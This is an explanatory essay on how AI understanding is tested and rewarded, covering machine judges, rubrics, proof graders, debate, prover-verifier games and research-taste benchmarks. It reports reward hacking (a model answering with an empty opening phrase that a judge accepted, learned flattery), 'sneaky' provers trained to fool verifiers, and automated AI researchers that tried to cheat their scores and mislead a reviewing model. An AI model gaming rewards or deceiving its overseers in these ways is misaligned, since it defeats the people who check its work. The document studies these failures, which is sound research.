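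The complaint about the chess records implies that if predicting human records mainly teaches a model to imitate them, models trained that way should barely improve at games nobody has played before. These results show that this forecast failed badly within eight months for systems that start from text prediction. The skill isn't limited to the largest companies either. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system based on an openly available model that scored 75.56 on the contest's public leaderboard. The system tested guesses about the rules with short bursts of moves and kept files of what it had confirmed and ruled out, though it had the advantage that people designed it for this contest.

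A narrower forecast about training on prediction alone may still be right. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, models that have only learned to predict text and don't reason before answering still did poorly on the original grid puzzles in March 2026. The models in the table have also had a great deal of reinforcement learning, and their developers haven't published how much of it resembled these games.

The games also test only part of understanding. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) objected that the original puzzles had a very specific structure, with a single correct solution that follows from the simplest rule. ARC Prize itself notes that the new games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. GPT-6.2 Astra got a perfect score on the new games, but its users complained that it couldn't work out what they wanted.

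### When the test becomes the reward

The earlier ARC puzzles show how a good test can become less informative. The foundation kept the test puzzles secret and made each one different, so that no system could memorise them. But a developer can have a model write new puzzles of the same kind and solve them, check the solutions automatically, and train the model on the reasoning that worked. After training on millions of these puzzles, the model will find little that is new in the secret ones. A high score is then evidence that the model has practised this kind of puzzle, but much weaker evidence of how it would handle a new kind.

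*ARC-AGI-3* argues that this has happened to both earlier versions, whether or not anyone intended it. While solving one puzzle, Gemini 3 Deep Think called the number 3 "green" and 6 "magenta", the colours ARC puzzles use, although the testers had given it only numbers and hadn't mentioned ARC. This shows that the model had seen a lot of ARC material, but not how much that raised its score. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) likewise concluded that reasoning models' performance still depended on what their training data covered.

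Goodhart's law applies to any of these tests once it is used as a reward. Cetin and colleagues have the best evidence that a teaching reward measures how well an explanation teaches. They ranked 16 explanations of each problem by reward, trained a separate student on the explanations at each rank, and found a correlation of 0.89 between rank and student performance. But the teacher wrote those explanations before it was trained on the reward. After 125 steps of training, its explanations still taught students well, but that is a short run, and the correlation could weaken in a longer one.

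Training on a test does less harm if the test varies enough. A model trained on ten games can learn a separate trick for each, but with a million games that have little in common, learning how to work out a new game may be easier than storing a trick for every one. Similarly, models trained on wandering taxi routes learned a better map than models trained on efficient ones. It is hard to make the games differ in ways that matter. A model could invent a million games that all reward the same few habits, and a program that counts moves wouldn't detect this.

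A trainer can also reward one sign of understanding and hold back another as a test. For example, a model could be rewarded for teaching and then tested on new games or what-if questions from experts. If its reward rose while its results on the hidden test stayed flat, it would probably be exploiting the reward. The hidden test would also become less reliable, because a developer who keeps whichever version does best on it is selecting for that test. But this happens slowly, since picking the best of 1,000 versions supplies only about ten bits of selection, whereas a reward in training can supply millions.

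People still have to write the hidden tests and replace them as they leak or become too easy. This costs less than marking, since one good game can test any number of systems. Faisal reports that the ARC Prize Foundation is already preparing the next version of its test for early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas instead of applying known ones. Those tasks may be harder to score without a person, because a program can count the moves in a game but has no obvious way to recognise a good new idea.

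## Whether machines can judge understanding in place of people

An AI model can produce a verdict on any piece of work, including work that no program can score, so developers use machine judges on essays, medical advice and research plans. A machine judge can run continuously and costs far less per answer than an expert. Whether its verdicts are good enough to train on depends partly on how it compares with the model it grades.

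Suppose one model has to explain why a feather falls more slowly than a stone, and another model judges the explanation. A judge that is weaker at physics may overlook a subtle error, or may mark down a correct explanation because it relies on the misconception that heavy things fall faster. An equally strong judge would avoid the crude mistakes, but it was probably trained on much the same text, so it may share the first model's misconceptions. A stronger judge would be better than either, but none exists for the strongest model.

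A judge weaker than the model can still assess answers that are easier to check than to produce, such as the factors of 30,031. A judge of equal strength can catch careless mistakes, since a model that makes one may not repeat it when it reads the answer afresh. The serious problem is errors that the judge and the model share.

Language models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that on one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Larger and more accurate models had especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that errors grow more alike as models improve, and that models used as judges give higher scores to models that resemble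 them. Using another company's model as the judge therefore helps less than one might hope.

### Asking a model for a mark

The simplest method is to show a model two answers and ask which is better. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, found that GPT-4 agreed with people's choices more than 80 percent of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. But when they swapped the order of the two answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in only 65 percent of cases. Weaker models nearly always preferred an answer padded with a reworded copy of its own list. They also found signs that models favoured their own writing.

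One of their smaller tests bears most directly on understanding. GPT-4 graded answers to mathematics questions, including questions it could solve when asked directly, and made mistakes on 14 out of 20. It tended to follow the wrong reasoning in the answers it was grading. When the researchers had it solve each problem separately before comparing the answers, it made mistakes on three. So a judge can fail to use knowledge it has, which is easier to fix than lacking the knowledge.

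GPT-4 is long out of date, but some newer models still show the order effect. In a 2026 test described below, swapping the order of two research proposals moved some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Developers can average the results from both orders, as the researchers did in that test, but a shift that large means the model's judgement wasn't firm.

A machine judge's biases matter more in training than in testing, because training rewards the model for exploiting them, as it does with any reward model. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) report an extreme case in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*. They were training a model with a machine judge that compared its answers with the correct ones, and the run collapsed. The model had started to reply with only an opening phrase such as "Let's solve this problem step by step", and the judge kept accepting this as correct.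 Some judges even accepted a single colon. The researchers fixed the fault by training a judge on examples of such empty answers, but they could do that only because the fault was obvious even to a non-expert.

### Rubrics

A rubric is a written list of criteria against which an answer is graded point by point. It breaks one vague question, whether an explanation is good, into several narrower ones that a judge is less likely to get wrong. A rubric for the feather might look like this:

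| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| States that air resistance slows both objects | 1 |
| States that the two would land together in a vacuum | 2 |
| Explains that air resistance is larger, relative to weight, for the feather | 4 |
| Correctly predicts what happens if the feather is glued to the stone | 3 |
| Claims that heavy things fall faster because they are heavy | −5 |

The judge decides whether each line applies, and a program adds up the points and divides by ten. An answer that mentions only air resistance and the vacuum scores 0.3. Adding the comparison with weight raises it to 0.7.

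Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used scores like these for reinforcement learning in *Rubrics as Rewards*. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, their best method beat training on a judge's single overall mark by roughly 30 percent. An AI model wrote the training rubrics, usually working from an expert's answer, so experts supplied the knowledge without marking the attempts.

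A rubric gives points only for what its writer foresaw. A pupil who explained the feather by counting collisions with air molecules might show a deeper grasp than the rubric requires and still lose points. A model can also learn the form of a high-scoring answer. Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, found that their models had learned to compliment the user's question and to praise their own answers, so they wrote another rubric to penalise this. The feather rubric has a similar weakness, because if the question about glue appears every time, a model can memorise the answer. The three points would then no longer measure its grasp of falling objects. A trainer would have to vary the what-if question for each attempt, and someone or something would have to know the answer to each new one.

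### A grader of proofs, and a grader of the grader

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), by Shao, Luo and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek, is the clearest attempt to train a judge of reasoning instead of just asking a model for marks. The system writes mathematical proofs in ordinary language, which no proof checker can read. Its training had these stages:

1. Mathematicians marked a sample of AI-written proofs. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound one with minor errors or gaps got 0.5, and a fatally flawed one got 0.
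2. A model learned to write a critique of each proof and give it a mark, earning more reward the closer its mark was to the expert's.
3. A second grader learned to check the critiques: whether the flaws they described were really there, and whether those flaws justified the mark. Its verdict became part of the first grader's reward.
4. The proof-writing model trained on the first grader's marks.

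The researchers added the third stage because a grader could earn the full reward on a proof that deserves 0 by giving it 0 and inventing a flaw. The mark would be right even though the grader hadn't understood what was wrong, just as a model can reach right answers through bad reasoning. With the second grader in place, the average quality of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the marks stayed just as accurate.

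The proof-writer also had to assess its own work. Its reward was

reward = 0.76 × mark for the proof + 0.24 × mark for the self-assessment

A correct proof that the model rates as correct scores 1. A fatally flawed proof scores 0 if the model rates it as perfect, but 0.24 if the model reports the flaw and describes it properly, which rewards disclosing the flaw.

As the proofs became harder to mark, the researchers began replacing human marks with repeated machine marks, and in the last two rounds of training they used no human marks at all. One grading model read each proof many times, and a flaw it reported counted only if most of a second model's checks confirmed it. The finished system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Using a large amount of computation, it also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university competition in which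 the best human score was 90.

The method gives each grader an easier job than the one below it, since confirming that a described flaw exists is usually easier than finding it. This helps much less with flaws that nobody reports. Repeated readings can catch such a flaw if the grader sometimes spots it. With a 20 percent chance of spotting it on each reading, the chance of missing it in 64 independent readings is less than one in a million. But if the grader never recognises that kind of flaw, rereading doesn't help, and the proof goes into the training data marked as correct.

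Mathematics also suits the method unusually well. A flaw in a proof is a specific step that doesn't follow, and two mathematicians who look at that step will nearly always agree about it, whereas two historians may disagree about a weak point in an essay on the First World War.

### Critics that help people judge

A machine can also point out flaws and leave the verdict to a person. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) reported that people found about 50 percent more flaws in a summary when they read a model's criticisms of it. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticise computer code. Contractors inserted bugs into programs and described them, so the researchers had known errors for training and testing. On programs with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred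 the model's comments to those of paid human reviewers 63 percent of the time.

The critic also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with it caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone and made fewer false reports. A critic speeds up the human judge but doesn't remove the need for one. It can also steer the judge's attention, since someone who has just read three confident criticisms of an argument may not look for a fourth. Saunders and colleagues also found that their models could recognise some flaws that they couldn't or didn't describe, so the critiques don't help a reader find those flaws.

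### Debate

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed having two copies of a model argue for opposite answers in front of a weaker judge, and rewarding the copy that convinces the judge. They hoped that lying would be harder than refuting a lie, which would make honest argument the best way to win.

They think a weak judge could be enough because the judge has to settle only the point where the debaters disagree. In a calculation with 1,000 steps, for instance, one debater might say the result is right and the other that it is wrong. The judge asks both what the value was at step 500. If they agree, the dispute lies in the second half, and otherwise in the first. About ten such questions narrow it to a single step, which the judge can check. In theory, debate with perfect play lets a judge settle questions far too large for anyone to check in full. Two perfect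 chess players, for example, can show a novice which side is winning by playing the position out.

Explanations are rarely a neat list of steps, and a dishonest debater can exploit this by building an argument from many plausible claims, one of which must be false, without either side being able to tell which. The honest debater then knows that the conclusion is wrong but cannot point to the error. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) changed the rules so that the second debater only has to give a probability for each claim, instead of finding the false one. They proved that the honest debater can then win without vastly more computing than the dishonest one uses, provided that the conclusion does not depend on tiny changes in those probabilities. That condition seems natural for an explanation with several independent supports,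 but much less so for a proof, which a single bad step invalidates.

Experiments on debate have had mixed results. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had models debate questions about a story that the judge could not read. Debaters could quote the story, and the quotations were marked as genuine. Human judges answered 88 percent of questions correctly, compared with 60 percent with no help, and weaker models acting as judges improved from 48 to 76 percent. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested a wider range of questions. Debate again helped when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked. When the judge had the same information but was less capable, as in mathematics, the results were mixed, and the judge sometimes did as well alone.

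Later results fit this pattern. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had people judge claims about COVID-19 and the climate, with debaters who could supply evidence the judges hadn't seen. The judges were about 10 percent more accurate after a debate than after hearing from a single AI adviser, and people who began with mistaken beliefs also improved, though by less. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated how often a weaker overseer would succeed against a system 400 Elo points stronger, a lead that usually means winning ten games out of eleven. The overseer's estimated success rate was 52 percent in debate, but only about 10 percent at spotting a flaw deliberately hidden in code.

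For understanding, the important case is when the judge lacks ability. Although a judge who has never seen a story can immediately follow a quotation from it, one who doesn't understand the physics in a debate can see every relevant fact and still side with the wrong debater. More facts may just give the dishonest debater more material for misleading arguments.

### Arguments a weaker checker can follow

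In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained a strong model, the prover, to write solutions to school mathematics problems that would convince a much smaller model, the verifier. The verifier learned to predict whether each solution was correct. In some rounds the prover was rewarded for convincing the verifier with correct solutions, and in others it played a "sneaky" role and was rewarded for convincing it with wrong ones. The verifier then trained on the solutions that had fooled it.

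As the rounds went on, the verifier became harder to fool and the helpful solutions became easier for people to check, although no person took part in the training. Training the prover on correct answers alone made its solutions so hard to read that people with limited time made nearly twice as many mistakes in judging them. The easy-to-check solutions were somewhat less accurate.

This is probably the most direct way to train for one sign of understanding, being able to explain. But the method depends on the answer key the researchers had, because without one nobody can tell which role produced a convincing solution. If a key covered only part of a subject, the habit of explaining clearly might carry over to the rest, but the persuasive habits might equally carry over instead.

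### Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

Some researchers have trained models without a separate judge or correct answers. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) had a model attempt each problem many times and rewarded the attempts that matched its most common answer. A seven-billion-parameter model rose from 12.9 to 40.2 percent on the 2024 AIME, a difficult school mathematics competition. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025) rewarded a model for being confident in its own words, and the model improved at mathematics about as much as one trained on correct answers.

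A small example shows where these models' gains come from. Suppose a model gives the right answer to problem A 45 percent of the time and one particular wrong answer 35 percent of the time, and on problem B the two figures are reversed. Its average accuracy is 40 percent. Rewarding the most common answer eventually makes the model always right on A and always wrong on B, which raises the average to 50 percent but makes the misconception behind B permanent. Zuo and colleagues' models did somewhat better than a majority vote on their answers before training would have, presumably because good habits from some problems helped with others.

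Part of the gain may not depend on rewarding majority answers. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a similar Qwen model with several kinds of reward. Rewarding correct answers raised its score on a set of mathematics problems by 29.1 points, rewarding majority answers raised it by 27.1, and giving rewards at random raised it by 21.4. Random rewards did little or nothing for models from other families. The training seems to have brought out a way of working that Qwen models already had, so their early gains are poor evidence that a reward measures anything.

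Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, found that rewarding majority answers at first worked as well as rewarding correct ones, but with longer training performance suddenly collapsed. The model had learned to give the same answer to every problem, which made its answers agree perfectly. *No Free Lunch* (2025) reports that rewards based on confidence also improved performance at first, then left models worse than they had started. The dilemma would predict this, because a model trained on its own agreement has a judge of equal strength that shares all its errors. Stopping early keeps the gains, but choosing when to stop requires some outside measure.

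### Choosing between research proposals

Most of these experiments used questions with known answers. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested machine judges on which of two proposals for AI safety research is better. That question has no known answer, because much of this research concerns risks from systems that don't exist yet. The benchmark's standard is the opinion of experienced researchers.

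Making 92 reliable comparisons took a lot of work. Baig and colleagues started with 93 proposals that people had written for a research fellowship at Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that might have prompted them, then wrote new proposals in reply, giving 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions. Ten safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept a comparison only if one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals after the discussion and had scored them at least two points apart. They also limited each proposal to ten comparisons, because one would otherwise have appeared in 40 of the 166.

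In the first round, researchers who had independently scored the same proposals agreed on which was better 53 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. After discussion, agreement between people in different pairs was 49 percent across all judgements, but it rose to 68 percent among judgements held with strong confidence. Discussion seems to have helped people learn which of their opinions deserved confidence.

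Recordings of the discussions show why people had disagreed. In 17 percent of cases one person had misread the proposal, and in 9 percent one didn't know about relevant earlier work. Discussion can clear up both problems. In 23 percent people had different expectations, for example about how well a technique would carry over to new situations, and in 21 percent they weighted importance, novelty and practicality differently. Neither more discussion nor more raters would necessarily settle these disagreements.

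For the final 92 comparisons, Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree with the benchmark 77 percent of the time. Often no one outside the original pair had scored both proposals, so they compared one outside researcher's score for each. For the 50 comparisons where the same outside researcher had scored both, agreement was 83 percent.

Claude Fable 5, the best of 19 models, agreed with the benchmark 60 percent of the time. The others scored within the range that guessing would produce, and the lowest scored about 41 percent.

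Even Fable 5's 60 percent is weak evidence of ability. With 92 comparisons, a model that guesses will typically score within five points of 50 percent, and the best of 19 such models would score about 60 percent by luck. Other findings suggest that Fable 5 was doing more than guessing. It improved from 48 to 60 percent when allowed to reason for longer, and by the same amount when it scored proposals one at a time. On the 74 comparisons between proposals that answered different questions, it scored 69 percent.

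Those figures imply that it got only about four right of the 18 comparisons where both proposals answered the same question, when guessing would have got nine. A likely cause is that the models dwelt on how well each proposal answered its question, although the researchers had told both people and models not to. The models gave this as their reason in 42 percent of their justifications on such pairs, against 5 percent on the rest. When the researchers hid the question, models improved by 17 points on these pairs. A judge that grades how well an answer follows its instructions will often be right, and a model trained to satisfy that judge would learn to follow instructions well.

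Giving the models examples of the researchers' past choices helped some models but not others. The models' justifications suggest that they used the examples to look up which techniques particular researchers liked, which would let them predict an opinion without sharing the reasons for it.

One objection is that neither side had a fair chance. The human judges had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals and another hour to discuss them, a total of ten minutes per proposal, and even the models that reasoned longest wrote only a few thousand tokens. A scientist deciding whether to spend four months on a project would think for days, look up earlier work and perhaps try a small experiment. Also, only the human judges discussed their judgements. Letting several copies of a model discuss each pair might help, though Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) found in *Debate or Vote* that most of the benefit of such discussion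 comes from taking a vote.

The objection is a stronger reason to doubt the comparison with people than to think the models judge well. TASTE doesn't show that researchers have good taste and models don't, because the researchers barely agreed until their most confident opinions were selected. The benchmark also can't reward a judge for being better than the researchers, since a model that could foresee which projects would succeed would lose marks wherever the researchers were mistaken.

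Skill at other tasks helped the models little on this test. Baig and colleagues point out that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents. The test is too small to rank the models reliably, because each score has a margin of error of about ten points.

*TastyBench*, an early-stage project from 2025, tried to replace people's opinions with a countable result by asking models to predict how quickly papers would gain citations. The models did poorly, but the researchers suspect that citations are a flawed measure of whether a project was worth doing.

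### Research where the results can be measured

In the same month as TASTE, Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* that AI did much better in the same field. They chose ten faults that existing tests can measure, such as deception, flattery and giving in to requests designed to get round a model's safeguards. For each fault, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train it out of a small model.

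Each copy read earlier research, proposed a method, trained the small model on one chip for about half an hour and received a score. It could see what the other copies had tried, and the search ran for up to 48 hours. The score combined three to five tests of the same fault. For each test, the researchers calculated what percentage of the gap between the starting score and a perfect score the method had closed, then took the geometric mean of these percentages. With three tests, a method that closed 80 percent of the gap on two and none on the third scored zero. This made it hard to score well by exploiting a single test.

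The best methods reduced all ten faults, including on a further test that the AI systems doing the research never saw, and still worked on larger models. For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety spent up to eight hours each and contributed 30 ideas for reducing seven of the faults. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. The AI systems cost about $4 an hour to run, and the people were paid $150.

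Chen, Wen and Kirchner warn against treating the comparison between people and the AI as a contest. The people could not revise their ideas after seeing a result, whereas the AI's figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, which inflates it. The check for side effects was also loose enough to miss a fall of about 11 points in general ability, and after training for several of the faults, the small models scored 9.5 to 12 points lower on following instructions.

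The AI researchers tried to cheat in 39 of their 1,601 attempts. In 26 of the 39, they reran an existing method to try to get a higher score by chance. In eight, they tried to mislead the model that reviewed their proposals. None of the 39 became a reported result, but the AI researchers were not trying hard to avoid detection, and a model more intent on a high score might try harder.

Opus 4.8 also took the TASTE test, where it judged research no better than guessing, even though it had been a productive researcher in the other study. It probably succeeded there because the work needed very little judgement in advance. When a trial takes half an hour, a researcher with poor taste can try 150 ideas and keep the ones that score best. The copies didn't search widely, since 98 percent of their methods for reducing flattery used one known technique. Starting them from a human expert's idea made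 no difference to the outcome.

In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) found that models can also show a kind of good taste when experiments return a score. The models chose experiments for eight AI research problems, and a separate model wrote the code and ran them, so that coding skill wouldn't affect the result. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human expert's scores with less than half the computing, at about a thirtieth of the cost. The margin of error is wide, with the true computing advantage between 1.15 and 4.4 times. Mowshowitz mentions that the writer Gwern sees serious problems with the benchmark. Still, it measures something different from TASTE, because a model that sees each experiment's score before planning the next is constantly corrected, while a model comparing two proposals on paper gets no such feedback.

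These studies suggest that machines can replace human judgement where the work itself soon produces a result, and that nothing yet shows they can do so elsewhere. This is a reason to turn as much of the judging of understanding as possible into questions with checkable answers. For example, a machine judge can ask a model what happens when the feather is glued to the stone and check the answer against a simulation, which takes far less taste than deciding which of two accounts of a war goes deeper.

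Automatic scores and human judgement are not fully separate, because many of the tests in the study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner relied on a machine judge. To test whether a model had become less deceptive in open conversation, the researchers had another AI model invent situations and grade the results. This seems to have worked, since lying about a stated fact is fairly easy to recognise and the researchers had checked examples by hand before accepting each of the standard tests. In a further experiment that used only such machine-graded conversations, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. That version reached an alignment score of 65 percent, against 72 for the one Anthropic released after its full training. By the machine judge's scores, a weaker model could therefore improve a stronger one.

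### Evidence that would justify trusting a machine judge

High agreement with people can't show that an automatic judge is reliable where people can no longer check its judgements, because it might agree with them on easy cases and fail on hard ones. To test this, researchers would need hard cases whose correct answers are known but weren't used to build the judge.

Mathematics now has many AI-written Lean proofs that few people could check by reading. Researchers could train a grader of ordinary prose proofs using only human marks on school-level problems. They would then give it prose versions of the hardest Lean proofs, some altered so that one step fails, and plot how often it accepts a broken proof against difficulty. If the error rate stayed flat well past the level of the people who marked its training problems, that would be real evidence that a machine grader can surpass the people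 it learned from. If the error rate rose, researchers would at least know how far to trust the grader.

The judge would also have to stay accurate while a model trained against it. The researchers would train a proof-writer for a long time to maximize the judge's marks, and at regular intervals they would translate a random sample of the accepted proofs into Lean. The sample would need to be large, because finding no false proofs among 3,000 shows only, with 95 percent confidence, that fewer than one in 1,000 accepted proofs is false. Even that rate could leave thousands of false proofs in a long training run.

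In experimental science the test would be slower. An AI judge could rank competing explanations of a puzzling result, and researchers would seal its rankings. Laboratories would then run a random selection of the experiments that could distinguish between the explanations. If the judge's rankings were consistently more accurate than the experts' over several years, in fields it had not been trained on, there would be some reason to trust it in a new field.

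Neither a proof checker like Lean nor a laboratory experiment can verify an essay about a war. People could use several machine judges with different training and look closely wherever their verdicts differ, though agreement would prove little because models share so many errors. Any further trust in a machine judge would depend on its record in subjects where answers can be checked, and on the assumption that skill at judging physics carries over to judging history.
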